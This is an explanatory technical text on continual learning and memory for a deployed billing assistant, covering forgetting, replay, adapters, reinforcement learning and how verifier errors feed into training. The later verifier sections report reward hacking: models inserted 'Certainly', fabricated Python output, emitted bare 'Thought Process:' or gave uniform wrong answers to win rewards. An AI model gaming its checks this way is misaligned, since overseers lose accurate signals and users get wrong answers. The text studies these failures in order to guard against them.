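Tablan and colleagues built several defences into their system. Their agents couldn't save anything in the middle of a conversation, when a confident mistake might still look like a success. After a failure without a correction, the agents could record only what to avoid. Software blocked any rule that left out an exact value from the correction, and the memory system merged duplicates, removed old entries and reconciled conflicting ones. The researchers tested these defences together, so the results don't show which matter most.

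A procedure for the billing service could combine these rules with expiry dates and regular tests:

1. Save a lesson only after staff or the billing records have confirmed the answer. If the service knows only that an answer was wrong, it records what to avoid and doesn't guess at the right answer.
2. Record the provenance of each entry: the conversation it came from, who or what confirmed it, the tariff code, the date and the version of the price list. Leave out names and account numbers. A customer's own preferences belong in that customer's record, where no other conversation can retrieve them.
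3. Search for contradictions before saving. If an existing entry covers the same situation and gives the same advice, add the new case to it as evidence. If the advice differs, look for a condition that separates the two, such as the date of a tariff change, and write one rule with both branches. If there is no such condition, suspend both entries and ask staff.
4. Give every entry an expiry date. An explanation of "standing charge" might last a year. Better still, don't store prices at all, and store a pointer to the price list instead. When a document changes, software suspends every entry that depends on it.
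5. Filter by tariff code and date before searching by meaning. If a retrieved entry conflicts with the current billing records, the records win.
6. Count how often the service uses each entry and how often the resulting answer is wrong. Suspend an entry after its second confirmed error.
7. Delete an entry together with everything that came from it, including summaries, merged rules and skills. The provenance records make these possible to find. Then run the anchor test set, since a change to memory is an update and needs approval like any other.
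8. Each week, answer a random sample of requests twice, with the memory on and with it off, and compare both answers with the right ones.

The last step is to measure the gain on the service's own requests. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, the memory corrects 15 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones. The net gain is one percentage point, with a standard error of roughly √(15 + 5)/1,000, or 0.45 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. The company can be fairly sure that the memory helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Staff should then trace the 5 spoiled answers to the memory entries that caused them, because those entries will keep causing errors until someone removes them.

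## Learning from use by changing the model's weights

Notes suit lessons that someone can write down, such as how the hourly tariff applies on bank holidays. It is much harder to write down how to work out which of three bills a confused customer means. Training on confirmed conversations can put this kind of skill into the weights, where it takes up no room in the context and the model doesn't have to reread it each time, as it does with a note. But the service already gives 9,200 correct answers a day using the same weights, and training on new cases can make some of those answers wrong.

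### Forgetting in a model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and learns two tasks in turn. Its losses are

task A: 4w²

task B: (w − 1)²

Training on A brings w to 0, where A's loss is 0. Training on B alone then moves w to 1, which lowers B's loss to 0 but raises A's to 4. B's loss doesn't depend on how well the model does A, so training doesn't stop before w reaches 1.

One remedy is to add a penalty for moving w away from the value that suited A. The penalty should be large if A's loss rises steeply and small if it hardly changes, which depends on the loss's curvature (its second derivative). Here the curvature is 8, so a move of d from the minimum raises A's loss by ½ · 8 · d², or 4d². Training on B with this penalty minimises

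(w − 1)² + 4w²

The slope, 2(w − 1) + 8w, is zero at w = 0.2, where A's loss is 0.16 and B's is 0.64. Neither loss is zero, because one weight can't be both 0 and 1.

A model with more weights has more room to learn B without raising its loss on A. Suppose A's loss is 4u² and B's is (u + v − 1)², so A doesn't depend on v. If both weights start at 0, plain training on B moves each to 0.5, and A's loss rises from 0 to 1. With the penalty, u stays at 0, v moves to 1, and both losses are 0.

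Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2016, applies the same idea to every weight in a network:

loss = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ_i F_i · (θ_i − θ_i^A)²

Here θ_i^A is the value of weight i after training on A, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F_i estimates the curvature of A's loss for that weight. The estimate comes from how strongly small changes in the weight affect the probabilities the model gives to its answers. The developer has to store the old weights and one value of F for each, so a model with 8 billion weights requires 16 billion extra numbers.

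The method assumes that each weight affects the loss separately, but in real networks the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. Suppose A's loss is 4(u − v)² and B's is (u − 1)² + (v − 1)². Moving both weights to 1 would solve both tasks. But A's loss has a curvature of 8 in each weight, so the penalty is 4u² + 4v², and training stops with both weights at 0.2 and a loss of 1.28 on B. The penalty can also be too weak. If A's loss is 4(u + v)², moving both weights from 0 to 0.2 raises it by 0.64, while the penalty rises by only 0.32.

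The curvature also describes the loss only near the old weights, and a long training run can move far from them. A company that adapts someone else's language model usually lacks the original training data, so it can't estimate F for most of the model's existing abilities.

### Other ways to limit forgetting

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. If a share r of the examples comes from A, the one-weight model minimises (1 − r)(w − 1)² + r · 4w², and w settles at (1 − r)/(1 + 3r). With 10% replay, A's loss is 1.9 instead of 4, and B's is only 0.09. With 50%, w is 0.2, the same as with the penalty. Replay needs no estimate of curvature and accounts for weights that work together, but it protects only the abilities that the stored examples exercise. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, calls replay the most direct remedy for forgetting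 but notes the cost of storage and the privacy problem of keeping old data, which for the billing company would be customers' conversations.

Distillation keeps a copy of the earlier model and trains the new one to give similar probabilities. This preserves the earlier model's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Suppose the earlier model gives last year's price a probability of 90%, and training puts equal weight on matching that prediction and on learning the new price. The best compromise for last year's price is the average of the two targets, 90% and 0%, which is 45%.

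Adapters leave the original weights frozen and add a small number of new ones. The commonest kind, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter contains 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly. While it is on, it also changes the answers to old questions, so an adapter can still cause forgetting. Sparse updates also train only a few weights, but these are existing weights in the model, such as those it uses most on the new examples.

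In online reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers after a verifier has scored them. GRPO, a widely used version, has the model answer each question several times and compares the scores within the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the right answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning limits forgetting because it changes few of the weights and keeps the model's probabilities fairly close to their old values.

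Test-time training adjusts the model's weights on each input, using a task that needs no labels, such as predicting parts of the input. Some versions undo the change afterwards, which prevents damage from building up but also means the model doesn't retain what it learned.

*Nested Learning*, a 2025 proposal by Behrouz and colleagues, builds different learning speeds into the model. Some parts update often to absorb recent experience, while others update rarely and keep what has held up over time. Suppose two parts each estimate a price, and each new example moves the fast part's estimate 10% of the way towards the observed price and the slow part's 0.1%. After the price changes, the fast part closes 90% of the gap within 22 examples, while the slow part needs about 2,300. A handful of mistaken examples would distort the fast part's estimate but barely affect the slow part's.

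| Method | What it protects | What it stores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature penalty | Weights that mattered to the old task | The old weights and a curvature estimate for each | Poor estimates in large networks |
| Replay | Abilities that the stored examples exercise | Old examples | Training time taken from new examples |
| Distillation | The earlier model's answers, right or wrong | A copy of the earlier model | Running two models during training |
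| Adapters | The original model, whenever the adapter is off | A small set of weights per task | Choosing an adapter for each request |
| Sparse updates | All the weights outside the selection | A record of the selection | Less room to learn |
| Online reinforcement learning | Behaviour close to the model's current habits | Recent answers and their scores | Generating and checking many answers |
| Test-time training with a reset | Everything, once the input is finished | Nothing lasting | Extra computation on every input |
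| Parts with different speeds | Whatever the slow parts hold | Fast and slow weights side by side | A new model design |

### Loss of plasticity

A model can retain everything it has learned and still become worse at learning new things. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and its remedies differ from those for forgetting.

One cause is that some units stop responding to their inputs. Many networks use units whose output is max(0, wx + b), where x is the input. If x lies between 0 and 1, w is 1 and b is −2, the output is 0 for every input. A small change to w or b leaves it at 0, so the slope of the loss with respect to w and b is also 0 and further training never repairs the unit. More units can get stuck this way over many updates. Weights can also grow so large that a normal training step hardly affects them.

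Repeated updates can reduce a model's plasticity, which is its ability to learn new tasks. To measure the loss, the developer has to train the much-updated model and a fresh copy of the original on the same new task. If the fresh copy reaches 85% and the updated one only 70%, the earlier updates have reduced plasticity by 15 points. Tests of old tasks can't detect this loss, because a model that can no longer change retains its old abilities perfectly. Continual backpropagation, a remedy from 2023, repeatedly resets a few little-used units to random values. A simpler remedy is to return occasionally to the original model and train it on all the saved data.

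The 2026 experiments described below train models in three to six stages, which is too few to show much about plasticity. A billing service that updated its weights every night would go through 365 stages a year.

### Measuring what an update changed

The usual measures start from a table of scores. Suppose a model trains on three sets of difficult billing questions in turn, and the company tests it on all three after each stage:

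| Latest training | Old tariffs | Refunds | Hourly tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Old tariffs | 90% | 55% | 22% |
| Refunds | 84% | 88% | 30% |
| Hourly tariff | 80% | 90% | 85% |

Write R(i, j) for the score on task j after stage i, with R(0, j) for the score before any training, and K for the number of stages. The measures are then

average performance = (1/K) · Σ_j R(K, j)

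backward transfer = average over k < K of [R(K, k) − R(k, k)]

forward transfer = average over k > 1 of [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)]

forgetting = average over k < K of [best score on k since stage k − R(K, k)]

Average performance here is 85%. Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score right after training on it. Old tariffs lost 10 points and refunds gained 2, so the average is −4 points. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helped with a task before the model trained on it. The gains were 5 points for refunds and 10 for the hourly tariff, so the average is 7.5 points. Forgetting is 5 points, the average of a 10-point loss on old tariffs and no loss on refunds. Unlike in backward transfer, the gain on refunds doesn't offset the loss on old tariffs.

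All four measures cover only the tasks in the sequence, but an update can also erode abilities of a large language model that no stage trained. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures forgetting by how much the model's loss rises on general text it hasn't trained on and how far its scores fall on multiple-choice tests. The tests cover four groups of abilities from a scheme called CapTrack: stored knowledge, reasoning, common sense and robustness, and languages.

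The largest recent example of such an update is Thomson, a model that the information company Thomson Reuters made by further training an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, for legal, tax and journalistic work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, put the final training run at under $450,000 and the whole development at about $40 million. They changed all the weights and say that their approach almost completely eliminated forgetting. Their own scores are less tidy:

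| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work, average | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| Long context | 53.0% | 75.3% |
| Following instructions | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Maths | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Factuality | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| Coding | 43.9% | 39.9% |
| Robustness | 66.7% | 60.3% |

The average over nine general abilities rose by 3.2 points, which supports the claim. But about three quarters of that rise came from long context alone, and the average hides losses in coding and factuality. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, but the coding loss is more likely to be real because coding also fell in the smaller Thomson model, from 39.8% to 37.4%. A four-point loss in coding would matter to a company that needs its model to write code.

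### How much to replay

Replay involves choosing how much of the training to spend on old material. Too little leaves the model forgetful, and too much leaves it slow to learn. A fixed share also ignores the fact that some abilities need more protection than others. Thede and colleagues tested a method that sets the share automatically while training language models on legal or German text:

1. Train a specialist on the new text alone and record its loss on each new passage. Record the original model's loss on each old passage.
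2. Before each training step, draw a pool of new and old passages twice as large as the step needs.
3. Score each passage by how far the current model's loss on it exceeds the recorded loss.
4. Train on the half with the highest scores.

A high score means that the model still has much to learn from a new passage or has forgotten some of an old one. At the start, the current model is the original model, so every old passage scores zero and nearly all the training uses new text. Replay of old passages increases only as the model forgets them.

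On legal text, the group compared this method with fixed 10% replay when both had learned the new material equally well. The loss of a 12-billion-weight model on general text rose by 0.071 with this method and 0.125 with fixed replay, a 43% reduction in forgetting. The improvement was smaller on the multiple-choice tests, where scores fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. On German text, the method's replay share was 24%. A fixed share of 32% gave about the same overall protection, but the model learned less German.

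The method also gave more protection to the subjects that would have lost the most without replay. For each extra point a subject would have lost without replay, it still lost an extra 0.78 points with the fixed 32% share, but only an extra 0.39 with the automatic share.

With this method, the developer doesn't have to search for a good replay share, but does have to train the specialist first and then score twice as many passages as the model uses. The method also needs suitable old text. The makers of the Qwen models haven't published their training data, so Thede and colleagues substituted another model's data. Forgetting measured by loss still fell substantially, but the advantage over fixed replay on the tests was smaller. The billing company would also lack the original training data if it used a bought-in model. It could replay its own old conversations, but these wouldn't protect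 the model's general command of Welsh, for example.

### Eight methods on the same tasks

Researchers usually test methods that change prompts and methods that change weights on different tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight of these methods on the same sequences of tasks. All but a few of the runs used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, rewrite the prompt or a playbook of advice. The others include ordinary fine-tuning, a form of distillation called SDFT, GRPO, and Cartridges, which trains a small add-on for each stage.

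The first sequence covered software tool use, then finance, then biology, with 500 training examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Some of the forgetting may have been of answer formats rather than knowledge, because each subject required a different format and an answer in the wrong one scored zero.

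The second sequence used facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good method should learn the changed facts and keep the others. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model without this trade-off, and the researchers conclude that online reinforcement learning updates facts best.

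That conclusion needs qualifying because each stage had only 50 test questions about changed facts, so 1.6 points is less than one question. Many of the "changes" were also only reformatting. When the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged the unchanged facts, although it still didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 before training, as did SDPO, which the paper counts as both distillation and online learning. The paper therefore still provides evidence that plain distillation is slow to replace old facts, but not that it corrupts other facts.

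The third sequence had very noisy feedback. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound prediction. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from around 50% to about 62%. But the test had 50 reports per year, and towards the end only one future year was left, so the final accuracy meant getting 31 of 50 right, which isn't far beyond what random guessing could produce.

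In a last test, both kinds of learning helped agents carry out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's success rate from 0% to 40%, but the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

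The broad pattern is plausible: prompt methods fit the latest stage quickly but do worse on later ones, distillation is steady but slow to update facts, and reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the reward. The differences are too small, and the model too old, to rank the methods. The comparison also left out retrieval, where the system looks up the current fact before answering. Even the best method scored below 0.25 on changed facts, so retrieval would be the obvious choice for a fact that changes, such as a price.

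### What to store where

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) classifies methods by when learning happens, where the result is stored and what drives the update. For a deployed service, the first decision is where to store a lesson, which depends mostly on how long the lesson will stay true and whether anyone can write it down.

| What the service has to learn | Where to put it |
|---|---|
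| This month's prices | The price list, which the service reads before answering |
| A customer's wish for paper bills | That customer's record |
| A rule that staff can state in two sentences | A note with an expiry date |
| Which bill a vague question refers to | The weights, by training on confirmed examples with replay or distillation |
| Which records to look up, and in what order | The weights, by online reinforcement learning, if software can reliably check the result |
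| How to avoid annoying customers | Notes written by staff, since complaints are too noisy a reward |

A lesson should generally stay outside the weights if it could change before the next update, concerns only one customer, or may have to be deleted on request. A lesson belongs in the weights if it is stable, applies to many requests and is hard to put into words. An adapter is the safer first step because the company can switch it off.

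Cost can also justify moving written guidance into the weights. Suppose every request needs 5,000 tokens of guidance. At 10,000 requests a day and £0.20 per million tokens, processing that guidance costs £10 a day. If training, testing and releasing an update costs £1,500, the move pays for itself after 150 days, provided the guidance stays true that long. Most of the £1,500 would probably go on testing, since each training stage in the comparison of eight methods took less than an hour on a machine with eight H100 processors.

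### Learning during deployment

GRPO needs several attempts at the same question, and a live service gets only one. A customer won't ask about the same refund eight times so that the model can compare its answers. CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", is a prototype that learns from single attempts:

1. The agent answers through an ordinary chat interface, and the system saves each conversation with a score from a verifier.
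2. Once enough conversations have accumulated, a second processor trains a LoRA adapter on random samples of them.
3. The system loads the new adapter while the agent keeps working.
4. Each conversation stays in the store for a limited number of updates, so that the model can learn from it more than once.

The last step is a compromise, because the saved answers come from an older version of the model. The system corrects for this with a ratio, the probability of the answer under the current model divided by its probability when the agent gave it. If the probability has risen from 10% to 15%, the ratio is 1.5. Training limits the ratio's effect on each update so that one old conversation can't have too much influence. In tests with one learning method, keeping conversations for more updates improved results up to 25 updates, but results became unstable beyond that.

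Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS with Qwen3-8B on 100 scenarios in which the agent had to obey complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. The scenarios came in five groups of 20, with these results:

| Method | Success on later groups | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
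| Earlier examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from the score alone, while SDPO also learns from written feedback. (In the comparison of eight methods, SDPO refers to a different procedure, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.) The final success rate overstates how well the learning methods do, because by then they have trained on all 100 scenarios. Success on later groups is the fairer measure, and at 61.2% it is still more than twice the starting rate.

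Examples in the context did not help here, but written corrections helped considerably in the banking study. The tasks and feedback differ, so neither result shows whether changing the weights or using notes works better in general.

CLaaS has not yet been shown to work in live operation. In its tests, the attacker was a model, the scenarios came from a benchmark, and a verifier scored every conversation. The scenarios were also separate, so a bad answer in one had no consequences in the next. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a much stricter standard for learning in use. The system must learn over one uninterrupted lifetime, with no labels marking where tasks begin and end, and no resets that erase the effects of earlier actions.

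### Evidence from industry

The five-year Bosch maintenance study is closer to real work. In it, continual learning lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40%. But a machine can follow only one maintenance schedule at a time, so comparing several methods on the same machine requires recorded data. The result is an estimate of what the company would have saved, assuming that different maintenance decisions wouldn't have changed the later data.

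Other industrial comparisons gave similar results. HKHLR, a centre for high-performance computing in the German state of Hesse, describes 260 experiments on forecasting factories' energy load. Continual methods predicted better over time than either a model that never changed or one retrained only on new data. *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things* applied replay to sensor data from three industrial cases. But benchmarks still simplify the problem. *InCLAD* (2026), which tests visual inspection of products, presents new components and datasets one after another but leaves out new cameras, changing quality standards and slow changes in what inspectors count as a defect.

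Systems that do learn in live operation tend to use simpler methods. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes one that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. Every night it trains new models on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, and tests them on the most recent day. It saves each version separately, then switches the live system to the new one. It gets the right answer for each finished job by measuring how fast the job ran.

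Retraining takes another step when one model depends on another. *Event-Driven ML Pipeline Orchestration for Manufacturing* (2026) describes factories where one model simulates a production line and a second learns to control the line by practising on the simulation. When conditions change, the simulation has to retrain and pass a test on past data before the controller can retrain, because a controller that practised on an outdated simulation would learn the wrong settings. The controller then has to pass its own test before it is used on the line.

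Training afresh on recent data avoids loss of plasticity because each night's model starts from scratch, but it also discards what earlier models learned from older data. If the billing company trained its request classifier on only the last 30 days, the training data would contain no questions about annual statements for most of the year, and the classifier would be least able to classify them in the week the statements went out. The company could fix this with little extra work through the simplest form of replay, keeping a few hundred confirmed examples from each month of the past year in the training data.

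## How errors pass between detection, checking and learning

Saved examples are only as reliable as the check that confirmed them, and that check may be least reliable on the requests the service most needs to learn from. Suppose the billing company's verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers to familiar requests but 50% of wrong answers to novel ones, because it has no more information about the new tariff than the service does. It rejects 5% of right answers to either kind of request. As before, the input detector flags 5% of familiar requests and 80% of novel ones.

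| Per day | Verifier alone | Detector and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers delivered, familiar requests | 70 | 67 |
| Wrong answers delivered, novel requests | 50 | 10 |
| All answers delivered | 8,860 | 8,308 |
| Share of delivered answers that are wrong | 1.35% | 0.92% |
| Requests passed to staff | 1,140 | 1,692 |

Both versions exceed the limit of 1 wrong answer in 1,000, by factors of about 14 and 9. Even a verifier that caught every wrong answer to a familiar request would let through the 10 wrong answers to novel requests, which alone slightly exceed the limit.

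Testing the detector and verifier separately would have underestimated how many wrong answers reach customers. A team that tested the verifier only on familiar requests would expect 80 a day without the detector, not 120. With the detector, the team might multiply the two miss rates, 20% and 10%, and expect only 2 of the 100 wrong answers to novel requests to reach customers. The actual number is 10, because the verifier does worst on novel requests, the ones the detector is meant to catch. It could be even higher, because the novel requests that the detector misses tend to be the ones that look most familiar. If the verifier accepted 80% of the wrong answers to those requests, 16 would reach customers. The company therefore has to run requests through the whole chain and count the errors on familiar and novel ones separately.

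The 50% is an assumption, and unfamiliar questions aren't necessarily hard. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers and found no consistent link between how hard a problem was and how often verifiers accepted wrong answers to it. But verifiers rejected more right answers on hard problems, often because they tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong. So if questions about the new tariff are also hard, a false rejection rate of 5% is probably too low.

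### Learning from accepted answers

The company's requirements allow the service to learn only from answers that staff or the billing records have confirmed. Training on everything the verifier accepts would take no staff time, and it would do limited harm on familiar requests, where only 70 of the 8,715 accepted answers are wrong. But on novel requests, the verifier working alone accepts 95 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so about a third of the training examples from these requests would be wrong.

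The detector doesn't improve that share. It reduces the accepted answers on novel requests to 29, of which 10 are wrong. But staff now answer the other 171 novel requests. If the service also learns from their answers, and staff make no mistakes, it learns from 200 answers to novel requests, of which only 10 are wrong.

Whether false lessons do lasting damage depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. Suppose that after each round of training, the service answers novel requests with the same mix of right and wrong answers that the verifier last accepted. The verifier could accept a random half of the wrong answers, or it could always accept the same half, such as those that apply the old evening rate, and reject the rest.

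| Rounds of training | Right answers, random half accepted | Right answers, same half accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 78% | 64% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 54% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 42% |

If the verifier's errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If its errors are consistent, the first round removes the mistakes it can detect. After that, it accepts every remaining mistake but only 95% of right answers, so mistakes slowly come to outnumber right answers. A test before training would give the same false acceptance rate in both cases.

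### Which verifier errors ruin training

Real training is less tidy, but a study from May 2026 found a similar division. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used reinforcement learning to train models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where software always knows the right answer. At each of up to 500 steps, a model made four attempts at each of 64 new problems, and training strengthened the attempts that the verifier accepted. The researchers added one fault at a time to a perfect verifier and then measured the models' true accuracy:

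| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

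Random errors and false rejections mostly slowed training, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind at the end. Models can often learn to avoid consistent false rejections. For example, when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

False acceptances that a model could learn to trigger did far more harm. When near misses counted as right, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, so the model had little left to learn from. When the word "Certainly" triggered acceptance, the model put it in front of mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off. When "python" was the trigger, the model wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output.

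To predict which phrases would be dangerous, Egashira and colleagues looked at how often the untrained model used each one and whether the answers containing it were better or worse than average. They measured the second with

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain phrase t

Here an answer's true advantage is the score a perfect verifier would give it, relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem. The phrase "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's answers and had a C of −0.13. Rewarding this phrase left the model with about 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" had a similar C but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model stopped using it and reached about 89% accuracy.

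The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm the model's learning. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The verifier made fewer errors at the start but did more harm, probably because the model learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

These were artificial faults on a single arithmetic task, though the main pattern also held in repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion weights. Ordinary judges can have similar faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge that gave too much credit to phrases that introduce reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

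### Other experiments with imperfect checks

Training can succeed with a verifier that makes many mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-weight model to write short programs and sometimes reversed the verdicts on all its attempts at a problem. If this happens with probability p, the average training signal is

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

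where A is the correct signal. At p = 20%, the signal is weaker but still points the right way, and the average score stayed within one point of training without errors. (The 95% interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.) Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts cost more, about 3.6 points at the models' best scores.

The same study replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The model being trained scored 0.487 out of 1 before training. After training, it scored 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each judge had only one run, but training with even the weaker one was much better than no training.

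False labels do more harm when they match mistakes the model already tends to make, as in the billing service. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a model's own wrong answers to mathematics problems as the answer key. Accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with a correct key. The loss grew steadily with the share of false labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Zhu and Kang attribute the loss to a loop of confirmation bias, in which the model easily earns rewards for answers it already tends to give. They also corrected human errors in 600 examples of database queries, 62% of which were faulty. Training on the uncorrected examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

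Repeated training on filtered outputs can also improve a model at first and harm it later. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simple statistical model, that with enough data in each round the learner converges on the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. Suppose the right figure is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round moves the model halfway to 11. A model that starts at 6 goes to 8.5, 9.75, 10.4 and 10.7, so its error shrinks for two rounds and then grows.

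Yi and colleagues also tried this with a model that had learned to draw handwritten digits from only 500 real images. It then trained for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own drawings that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the drawings became much worse. But the best verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the filtering passed on knowledge the verifier already had. With weaker verifiers, the drawings stopped improving early or even got worse.

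Some methods have no outside verifier and instead reward an answer for matching the most common answer among the model's own attempts. This can work surprisingly well at first. Suppose the right answer is 15 and eight attempts give 12, 12, 9, 20, 7, 31, 4 and 18. The most common answer, 12, is wrong, but six of the eight attempts correctly get no reward. Gupta and Joshi report a case where only 37% of the most common answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. One model's score on competition mathematics rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, though it may have seen some of those problems before.

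In longer training, a model rewarded for agreement can make its answers agree without making them right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward pushes a model towards its own most likely answer, right or wrong. In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model worked out the right answers to two unrelated science problems, then answered 0 to both and earned full reward because all its attempts agreed. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), comparing answers to an original question and a rephrased one kept the votes accurate for longer, but rephrasing won't help a billing service that has only last year's price.

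### Outcomes that nobody sees

Customers can complain only about answers they receive. With the detector and verifier in place, the service withholds 1,692 answers a day, and complaints can't reveal that 968 of them are right. The delivered answers also aren't typical, since the service answers half of all novel requests correctly, but two thirds of the answers it delivers to such requests are correct.

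This also affects the verifier if the company retrains it on delivered answers. Every wrong answer in the training data would be one that the current verifier had missed, so the new verifier might no longer recognise the mistakes that the old one caught. The problem is harder in systems such as loan approval, because a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The billing company's staff answer every withheld request, so the company can save the service's draft and compare it with the staff's answer.

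The remedy is to audit random samples of both delivered and withheld answers, with staff working out the right answer without seeing the service's. The company can audit the two groups at different rates if it weights each audited answer by 1 divided by its chance of selection. For example, if it audits 10% of withheld answers and finds that 97 were right, it can estimate that the service withheld about 970 right answers.

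The same idea applies to training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model, estimates how many were mistaken and corrects the training signal. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the final score was 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it.

### Updates that make old measurements wrong

After the service learns the hourly tariff, questions about it are no longer novel, but a detector with the old settings will keep sending 160 of them a day to staff. Conversely, the service can forget how to answer requests that the detector still treats as familiar. If the detector uses the model's own features, changing the weights also changes those features, so the stored averages no longer apply.

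The verifier's error rates also change with the model it checks. The one described earlier caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to reason consistently from an early mistake. Since the verifier accepted 32% of the weak model's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger model's, the stronger model would have to make 61% fewer mistakes to keep the number of accepted wrong answers the same.

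After each update, the company should therefore recalibrate the parts around the model:

1. Recompute the detector's stored features and reset its threshold on recent familiar requests. Treat a newly learned kind of request as familiar only once the service has passed a test on it.
2. Collect wrong answers from the new version and measure how many the verifier accepts. Wrong answers from the old version may be too easy to catch.
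3. Refit the confidence scores on requests that resemble current traffic.
4. Repeat the calculation for the whole chain, with the new error rates for familiar and novel requests.

### Answers that change later requests

The service's answers also affect what customers ask next. A customer who hears the wrong payment date pays late and then asks about the late fee. If each wrong answer leads on average to r more wrong answers, the total is

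first errors / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. With r = 0.2, 77 wrong answers a day become about 96.

Feedback can also hide a failure. If customers on the new tariff get poor answers and start phoning instead, the service receives fewer of the requests it handles badly, and its measured accuracy rises. Other customers may learn which wording gets a refund and share it, so more requests exploit the verifier's weakness even if the model never changes. And if the company turns the service's answers into help pages, a verifier that checks answers against them will confirm the service's own mistakes.

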